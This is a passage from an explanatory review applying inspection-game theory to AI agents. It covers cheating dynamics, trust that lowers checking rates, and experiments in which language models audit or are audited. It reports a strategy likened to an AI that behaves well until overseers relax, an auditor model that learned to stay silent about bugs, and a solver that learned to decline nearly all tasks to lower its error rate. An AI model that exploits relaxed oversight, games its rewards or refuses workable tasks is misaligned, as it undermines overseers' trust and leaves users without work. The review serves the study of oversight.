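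When inspectees can choose how much to cheat, and the fine is proportional to the amount, the equilibrium determines only the average amount of cheating. The same inspection rate can occur with a few suppliers that skip whole jobs or many that each skip a little. In *Inspection games in a mean field setting*, Kolokoltsov and Yang (2015) model inspectees that, instead of imitating others, plan how fast to change their level of cheating, given how much the whole population cheats. They solve the game for an infinite number of inspectees and show that the solution is nearly an equilibrium for a large finite number N of them, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

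### When every agent plays both roles

Agents that trade with one another may all be able to both inspect and cheat. The example below isn't from the literature, but it follows entirely from the payoffs in the table. It again uses the donation game, in which each player can give up 1 so that the other gains 3. Each inspection lowers the inspector's payoff by 0.1. Inspectors check every partner and cooperate only with those that would cooperate with them. Blind cooperators always cooperate without checking, and defectors never cooperate.

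| | Meets an inspector | Meets a blind cooperator | Meets a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector gets | 1.9 | 1.9 | −0.1 |
| Blind cooperator gets | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Defector gets | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Let i, b and d be the shares of inspectors, blind cooperators and defectors. With random partners, an inspector expects to earn 1.9 − 2d, a blind cooperator 2 − 3d and a defector 3b. Inspectors and blind cooperators earn the same amount, 1.7, when d is 0.1. Defectors also earn 1.7 when b is 1.7/3. The rest point is therefore 10% defectors, about 57% blind cooperators and 33% inspectors.

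These are the usual ratios. An inspector loses 0.1 by inspecting and keeps the 1 it would have given a defector, so c/r is 10%. The ratio g/f is 1/3, as it was for the FairBot in the same game.

The mix doesn't last. When there are no defectors, blind cooperators earn 2 and inspectors 1.9, so blind cooperators displace the inspectors whose checks kept defectors out. Once the inspectors are gone, defectors earn 1 more than blind cooperators and displace them. Nothing then displaces the defectors. A lone inspector among them loses 0.1 in every encounter and finds nobody to cooperate with, while the defectors get 0.

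Under the replicator equations, the ratio of inspectors to blind cooperators grows at the rate d − 0.1, and the ratio of defectors to blind cooperators grows at the rate 1 − 3i. Linearising the equations near the rest point, which means replacing them with straight-line approximations, gives the eigenvalues 0.033 ± 0.236i, where i is now the square root of −1. The imaginary part means that the shares oscillate, and the positive real part means that the oscillations grow, by a factor of about 2.4 per cycle. A mix that starts one percentage point away from the rest point will be about six points away after two cycles.

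With separate populations, the loops neither grew nor shrank. Here all three types share one population, so an increase in defectors crowds out inspectors, which makes defection even more profitable. An increase in inspectors also crowds out defectors, which makes inspection less worthwhile and dampens the loops. The first effect is three times as strong, because an exposed defector loses 3 and the inspector that exposes it saves only 1, so almost any starting mix eventually ends in universal defection.

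Recovery requires a group of inspectors. If a share i of the population inspects and the rest defect, each inspector's expected payoff is 2i − 0.1, which is positive when i is above 5%. Blind cooperators raise this threshold because defectors profit from exploiting them. If 20% of agents cooperate blindly, inspectors earn more than defectors only when the inspectors' share exceeds 15%.

### What keeps cooperation going

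The next table applies four changes to the example. The third column shows how much a small disturbance grows in one cycle.

| Change | Defectors at the rest point | Growth per cycle | Inspectors needed to recover from defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 2.4 times | 5% |
| A check costs 0.01 instead of 0.1 | 1% | 1.3 times | 0.5% |
| A defector exposed by an inspector also pays a fine of 2 | 10% | 2.6 times | 2.5% |
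| Every defector pays a fine of 0.5 in each encounter, checked or not | 10% | 1.7 times | Any number |
| One encounter in ten is always with an agent of one's own type | 11% | 2.2 times | Any number |

Checks that use fewer resources help in every respect, but they only slow the spiral and don't stop it. A fine imposed only when an inspection exposes a defector makes recovery easier but the spiral slightly worse, because the defector loses 5 instead of 3 while the inspector still saves only 1.

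A fine that doesn't depend on the partner's inspection works better. A platform could impose one if it learned about bad work in some other way and could tell a defector from an inspector that refused to deal with one. Once this fine exceeds 0.1, defectors do worse than a lone inspector, so the population can escape universal defection. Once it exceeds 1, agents do better by cooperating than by defecting, even among cooperators that never inspect, so inspection is unnecessary.

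Clustering has a similar effect. If agents meet their own type in more than 5% of encounters beyond what chance would produce, a few inspectors can find enough partners to spread among defectors. If that share is above one third, blind cooperators can spread without any inspectors. Copies of one agent that deal mainly with each other would be clustered, and so would agents that keep returning to the same partners.

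In the last two rows of the table the population escapes defection but still doesn't settle. It cycles through all three types and spends longer and longer near each extreme. Random switching between strategies limits how long these stays become. The rates here use a unit of time in which a strategy that earns 1 more than another multiplies 2.7-fold relative to it. With the original payoffs and no fines or clustering, the population no longer gets stuck in universal defection if about 0.4% of agents pick a strategy at random in each unit, because enough inspectors keep appearing. From there up to about 1.6% the population cycles indefinitely, and above that the mix settles down. A cycle lasts about 27 units, so 1.6% per unit adds up to a lot of random switching over a cycle. Programs that publish their inspection rule before others choose how to behave avoid the problem in a different way.

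### Checking a familiar partner less often

These agents meet a stranger every time, whereas Han, Perret and Powers (2020), in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, study partners that meet repeatedly and can check less as trust builds. Their donation game has a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, and lasts 50 rounds on average. Checking what the partner did in a round costs 0.25.

The trusting strategy starts as tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move, checking that move every round. Once the partner's cooperations outnumber its defections by three, the strategy always cooperates and checks only a quarter of the time. If it catches a defection, it returns to tit-for-tat permanently. An exploiting strategy cooperates until it has earned this trust and then always defects. The other strategies are plain tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperation and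 unconditional defection.

In a population of 100 agents that imitated successful strategies, the trusting strategy was the most common when each check reduced the checker's payoff by between 0 and about 0.3. Above that range, unconditional defection took over. Over 50 rounds with a cooperative partner, the trusting strategy loses about 3.7 in payoff to checks, compared with 12.5 for tit-for-tat. Adding the trusting and exploiting strategies to the other three generally increased cooperation, even when checks greatly reduced payoffs.

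Exploiters do badly because checking a quarter of the rounds is enough to catch them early. By Han and colleagues' formulas, an exploiter defects about four times before the trusting partner notices, and earns 10.25 over 50 rounds. It would have earned 46.3 by staying trustworthy. Exploiting a population of trusting agents earns more than staying trustworthy only if they check less than about one round in 29. Han and colleagues therefore find that an intermediate checking rate is best. When a check takes little from an agent's payoff and agents check too rarely, adding trust reduces cooperation. Exploiters also dominate when the partners meet for only 20 rounds and the stakes are very high compared with what a check takes from the payoff.

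After trusting agents catch a defector, they keep checking that partner in every remaining round, and each check lowers their payoff. As a result, they have to make up about 23% of a population that otherwise consists of unconditional defectors before they earn more than the defectors do. If they could stop dealing with a partner after one bad round, the figure would be below 3%. AI agents can usually do this, so trusting ones would probably do better than they do in the model.

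In another respect it may be too optimistic. New strategies appear so rarely that one always takes over or dies out before the next arrives, so the population hardly ever contains a mixture like the one in the three-strategy example. The checking rate is also fixed. If agents could vary the rate, one that checked slightly less would earn slightly more among trustworthy partners, and others would copy it until exploitation became worthwhile again. Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, list clustering and the evolution of the checking rate as future work.

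Perret and colleagues extend the model to other games and to agents that sometimes make mistakes. One accidental defection ends cooperation between two tit-for-tat players, while a trusting agent often doesn't notice it and keeps cooperating. In the prisoner's dilemma, trust increased cooperation most when agents made mistakes in 2–3% of rounds. In games where each player wants to cooperate as long as the other does, trust made little difference unless agents made mistakes. Perret and colleagues also compare the exploiting strategy to an AI system that behaves well until its overseers relax.

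In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) return to separate populations, with users who may check and developers who may sell unsafe AI. Some users start to trust a developer after a run of safe rounds, and others give up on one after a run of unsafe rounds and then rarely check it. Both avoid the expense of checking every round. Whether agents copied each other or learned from their own results, Bashir and colleagues found three long-run outcomes: unsafe systems that nobody uses, unsafe systems that everybody uses, and safe systems that everybody uses. The safe outcome required a penalty larger than the extra cost of safety, and checks cheap enough for users to make at least occasionally. The payoffs suggest why both are needed. Checking limits what a user loses to an unsafe developer, since the user can leave after one round. But once every developer is safe, users who never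 check earn the most and replace those who do, so only the penalty keeps developers from selling unsafe systems.

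## Experiments with language-model agents

Unlike the simulated agents in the last section, language models don't follow a rule a few lines long, and the claim that inspection theory applies to them could mean three things. First, the formulas c/r and g/f might predict what a model does when first told about the game. Second, they might describe how two models behave after training against each other. Third, an owner might get better results by setting inspection rates with the formulas, regardless of what the model would do on its own. So far the evidence is mostly against the first claim, limited on the second and indirect on the third.

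### Whether a model can check 20% of the time

Inspectors need to be unpredictable, but language models are bad at this, even though they choose their words partly at random. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise, repeating the same request 100 times. When they asked for a "1" 45% of the time, the model gave it 2% of the time. Seven other models behaved similarly, almost never giving an answer with a stated probability below 50% and nearly always giving one above it. Raising Gemini's temperature, the setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, had almost no effect.

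If A were a model like these and its owner told it to check each delivery with a 20% chance, it would probably check almost none, and B could cheat freely. If the owner told it to check 55% of deliveries, it would check nearly all of them.

Asking for several decisions at once improves the average but leaves the choices too regular. Yang and Zhang asked models for ten answers in a row, each with a 15% chance of being "1". Most models gave exactly one "1" far more often than the 35% expected by chance. An inspector like this effectively has a fixed quota of one check per batch, so a counterpart that has seen the check can cheat on the remaining deliveries.

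### Whether a model aims at the right rate

A model that can't randomise might still be able to identify the right rate. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested the two abilities separately on six recent models. Three have public weights (Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5) and three are commercial (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash).

The game was a version of matching pennies, in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. An inspector and a cheat are in the same position, because the inspector wants to check exactly when the other cheats. The table shows one version, with payoffs in dollars. Foster did not use the inspection labels, and the models saw only neutral letters.

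| | Column cheats | Column is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Row checks | Row: 80, Column: 10 | Row: 10, Column: 20 |
| Row does not check | Row: 10, Column: 20 | Row: 20, Column: 10 |

Row loses 10 by checking Column when Column is honest, and gains 80, minus the same 10, by catching Column cheating. Column should therefore cheat 10/80 of the time, or one time in eight, and Row should check half the time. If the reward for a catch falls from 80 to 40 or 20, Column should cheat more often, but Row should still check half the time.

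All six models responded to their own prize instead. When they reasoned before answering, they checked more often as the prize rose, and at the highest prize they checked in 95% to 99.7% of replies. People had done so 96% of the time in the laboratory experiment that Foster adapted. An opponent that noticed this would always be honest, and Row would then earn little more than $10 a game, compared with $18.75 in equilibrium. A buyer with the same habit would deter cheating but spend far too much on checks.

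In the other role, most of the models cheated less when Row's prize rose from 20 to 40, as they would in equilibrium. Raising the prize to 80 halves the equilibrium cheating rate again, but it made almost no difference to how often most of the models cheated. GPT-6 Luna adjusted more steadily. It cheated 34% of the time at a prize of 40 and 23% at 80, compared with equilibrium rates of 25% and 12.5%.

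At the lowest prize, neither of Row's options looks better than the other, and all six models chose whichever option the prompt listed first in at least 96% of replies. Their average inspection rate was close to one half only because Foster listed each option first in half of the prompts. Anyone who knew the order of the options could have predicted nearly every choice, so an average rate that matches the formula is weak evidence that a model is playing the equilibrium.

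Foster also gave the models a task with no opponent, in which the prompt told them what probability to use. None did this reliably unaided, and showing them their earlier choices did not solve the problem. A tool that returned random numbers brought them much closer to the specified probability. In the game, however, most of the models remained exploitable even with the tool, presumably because a random number doesn't help when the model's target rate is wrong.

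Each model played a single round for imaginary money, so it could not learn from its opponent. More rounds might improve its play, but they would also help the opponent. Foster points out that copies of a model may share its habits, so an opponent may be able to use what it learns from one copy against the others.

The obvious solution for an owner is to have ordinary code calculate the inspection rate and use a random number to choose which deliveries the model checks. The formula can then be useful even if the model would never have followed it on its own.

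### Paying for an investigation

Models respond to the payoffs from investigating. In *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025), Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues had GPT-4o and Mistral Large play a regulator, a developer, a user and a commentator. The commentator could pay to find out whether the developer's product was safe before recommending it. Both models investigated when accurate recommendations improved the commentator's reputation enough. When accuracy did not improve its reputation, a larger loss for a wrong recommendation made the models more likely to investigate.

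This problem was easier than Foster's because the commentator's payoff does not depend on how often developers cheat. If the user follows its advice, the commentator should investigate whenever doing so would reduce its payoff less than the mistakes it would otherwise make. A player that considers only its own payoffs gets this right. The same approach misled Foster's models, so success here doesn't suggest that a model would find the right inspection rate against a counterpart that reacts to it.

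### Audited proposals between two agents

In Bańka and Chudziak (2026), *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, one GPT-4.1 agent inspects another, but the experimenters choose how often. A Trader proposes a financial trade and a Risk Manager accepts or rejects it. The Trader can attach four claims that a program can check: the purpose of the trade, whether its risk is within the limit, whether its exposure to price changes is within bounds, and how confident the Trader is. With a set probability, an audit compares some or all of these claims with the truth. Audits are always accurate, and each one slightly reduces the pair's joint payoff.

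Bańka and Chudziak ran 200 trades for each setting and repeated them with five random seeds. They concentrated on trades that were only just within the limits. When the Trader attached claims, the Risk Manager approved more than 96% of these trades. The joint payoff was then 1.64 per trade with no audits and 1.54 when every trade was audited. Without claims, approvals ranged from 9% down to zero, and the joint payoff fell from 0.24 to −0.07 as audits became more frequent.

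The claims therefore produced most of the benefit, and the audits on their own slightly reduced the joint payoff. The claims' benefit was partly due to the experiment's rules, which required the Risk Manager to reject any borderline proposal without them. Bańka and Chudziak acknowledge that they did not test a Trader that explained itself in ordinary prose, so the experiment can't separate the value of checkable claims from the value of more information.

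They also changed the incentives while keeping the audit rate at 30%. A Trader gains V when it gets a bad trade approved and loses L when it fails an audit. If we ignore the small cost of writing the claims, g is V and f is V + L, so the deterrence rate is V/(V + L). The third column of the table applies this formula, and the last two columns give the results.

| Gain V | Loss L | Audit rate needed to deter | Audits that failed | Approved trades that broke the limits |
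|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 20% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 1 | 67% | 20% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 4 | 20% | 17% | 0.0% |

An audit rate of 30% should deter misreporting only in the last row. In the middle row, a Trader that cared only about its payoff would have misreported every time, but the Trader in the experiment failed audits no more often than in the first row. Bańka and Chudziak conclude that their protocol withstands strong temptation. The results fit at least as well with a Trader that hardly responds to the payoffs, perhaps because its developer trained it to be honest.

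The low rate of bad approvals also doesn't show that the audits worked. Seventy percent of the trades went unaudited, and those should have contained false claims about as often as the audited ones. If most of the false claims had hidden trades that broke the limits, many more bad trades would have been approved.

A further test varied how many of a report's four claims each audit checked. Reports failed 26% of full audits but never failed audits of a single randomly chosen claim. Bad approvals stayed at about 1% or below in both cases, which Bańka and Chudziak interpret as deterrence by spot checks. But if a quarter of the Trader's reports still contained a false claim, at least 6% of reports should have failed the single-claim audits. Either the Trader reported more honestly when it faced smaller audits, or the single-claim audits missed problems, and the results are consistent with both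 explanations.

None of these four studies has untrained models play A and B, with one choosing how often to check and the other how often to cheat, and then changes the penalty or the cost of a check. None lets the agents read each other's code. Most of the evidence that the formulas predict the behavior of untrained models poorly comes from matching pennies, a game with the same structure as an inspection but none of the real-world context.

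### Training a solver against an auditor

Agarwal and colleagues, whose audit rate matched g/f, also trained two models to play against each other. Both began as copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small programming model. The solver receives a programming task and either writes code or declines. The auditor reads the code and either writes one test that should expose a bug or stays silent. A program then runs the code and the test to determine which model was right. The solver commits a violation when it submits wrong code, which Agarwal and colleagues call a hallucination. If it can't do a task, it can comply by declining.

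In their simplified model of this game, the solver misbehaves at the familiar rate c/r. Here c is the payoff the auditor gives up to run an audit plus the auditor's penalty for a false accusation, and r is the auditor's reward for catching misbehavior plus the same penalty.

Suppose the auditor loses 0.1 for each audit, gains 1 for catching misbehavior and loses 0.5 for a false accusation. The solver then misbehaves 0.6/1.5, or 40%, of the time. Without the penalty for false accusations, it would misbehave only 10% of the time, because auditing would be less risky for the auditor.

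An extension of the model covers solvers that don't always achieve what they intend. If honest work goes wrong with probability ε, and dishonest work turns out fine with the same probability, the required audit rate is g/((1 − 2ε)(d − a)f). For A's checks, which catch 80% of cheats and accuse 5% of honest agents, the required rate is 26.7% when ε is zero. It rises to 33.3% when ε is 10%, because B's choice has less influence on whether it gets punished.

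### Why training may not reach the equilibrium

Like imitation, training gradually makes behaviour with higher payoffs more likely instead of jumping to the best rate, so it can produce the same loops as a population of imitators. Agarwal and colleagues cite mathematical results showing that a broad class of gradual learning rules can circle a mixed equilibrium without reliably settling there. They also doubt that one set of weights can produce the right pair of rates for every task.

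The researchers would prefer a solver that behaves well and an auditor that rarely has to act, but that state is not an equilibrium and can't last under fixed rewards. But models take time to change, so somebody who keeps adjusting the rewards might hold them close to it.

In one of Agarwal and colleagues' comparison runs, which used a fixed set of default rewards, the auditor was declining to test 99.7% of the time at a check partway through training. They attribute this to the inspection problem, since the auditor had too little incentive to keep testing as the solver improved. That can't be the full explanation, because about 60% of the solver's answers to held-out tasks were still wrong at the end, which left plenty of bugs to find. The default rewards also penalized the auditor by 1 for a false alarm and 2 for an unusable test, but carried no penalty for staying silent about a bug. An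 auditor that wrote poor tests would therefore have learned to stay silent however often the solver was wrong.

### A controller that keeps changing the rewards

The main run had 80 rounds. In each round, a controller chose either the default rewards or one of seven variations, such as a higher reward for declining or a heavier penalty for missing a bug. The solver then trained for 75 steps with the auditor fixed, and the auditor trained for 75 steps with the solver fixed.

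After each round, the controller scored the pair on tasks outside the training set. The pair earned 1 point for correct code, 0.5 for wrong code that the auditor caught, and 0.1 for declining. It lost 0.3 points for a false alarm and 1 point for wrong code that the auditor missed. These point values represent what the people in charge want, and they stayed the same while the models' rewards changed.

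The controller chose the next set of rewards by giving each set a random score centred on its average result so far and picking the set with the highest score. Scores varied more for sets it had tried less often, so those sets still had a chance of being picked. Older results counted for less, because the same rewards may have a different effect once the models have changed.

The models also need time to respond before the rewards change again. In single runs with about the same total training, 40 long rounds worked best, 80 worked less well, and 160 short ones worked worst.

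### What the controller achieved

On 200 held-out tasks, with eight tries at each, the share of tries that produced wrong code fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. The share ended at 59.8% under the fixed default rewards, 60.8% under a fixed reward of 1 or 0, and 62.2% for a solver trained without an auditor. The reported 52% reduction is relative to 59.8%, the best of these baselines.

The improvement partly carried over to LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. On 400 of these problems, the solver submitted wrong code 56.75% of the time, compared with 84% for the solver trained on the fixed 1-or-0 reward, a relative reduction of 32%.

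Much of the gain came from declining tasks. When Agarwal and colleagues forced the trained solver to answer every LiveCodeBench problem, it got 85% wrong, about the same share as the original model. It had apparently not become much better at programming there, but it had become better at recognising what it couldn't do. On the problems it would have declined, 99% of its forced answers were wrong. On the first set of tasks, 86% of such answers were wrong, so the solver was declining some tasks it could have done.

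A client that needs working code may not consider this an improvement. On LiveCodeBench, the solver completed fewer problems than the solver trained on the 1-or-0 reward. The solver and auditor together also scored lower on the controller's points system than the pair trained on that reward, the original model or the solver trained alone. Agarwal and colleagues attribute these results to a mismatch between the training tasks and LiveCodeBench, which made the solver decline too often. The points system probably contributed to the low score, since wrong code that the auditor catches gets five times as many points as declining.

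The rate of wrong code means little by itself, because a solver can lower it by declining tasks. In another run, they trained a solver without an auditor and gave it a reward of 0.1 for declining. It learned to decline 97.5% of the time on the first set of tasks and every time on LiveCodeBench, so its rates of wrong code were 1% and zero, the lowest of all.

### What the comparison leaves open

Each of the main results comes from a single training run, so luck may account for some of the difference. It is also unclear how much the controller's choices mattered. Over the 80 rounds, it used each of the eight sets of rewards between 8 and 11 times, close to what random choice would produce, and its final estimates of their value all lay between 0.260 and 0.278. None of the main baselines switches between the same sets at random, so the benefit could have come from the variety of rewards, or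 from the sets that gave a higher reward for declining, without any help from the feedback.

The trained auditor added little once training was over. Agarwal and colleagues paired solvers and auditors from different stages of training and scored each pair on the points system. The earliest pair scored −0.053. The final solver scored 0.176 with the earliest auditor and 0.213 with the final auditor. The auditor may still have mattered during training, when its tests affected what the solver earned.

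The experiment also doesn't test the equilibrium formula. Agarwal and colleagues assume that earlier training has given the solver some gain g from plausible wrong answers, but they don't measure it, and they evaluate the models' learned behaviour without comparing it with c/r and g/f. The controller sets rewards by trying different values and recording the results, not by using the formula, so its success would be better evidence for adjusting incentives during training than for any particular inspection rate.

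Inspection is also unusually easy in programming, because running the code shows who was right. For work without such a test, Agarwal and colleagues propose sending a judge every answer the auditor flags and a random sample of the answers it passes. Neither the solver nor the auditor would know in advance which unflagged answers the judge will see, and both could be penalized for a missed error. The auditor could then no longer hide errors by staying silent. The solver's loss when caught would still have to outweigh its gain from misbehaving, and the judge would have to reject bad work more often than good work. Agarwal and colleagues have not yet tested this scheme.
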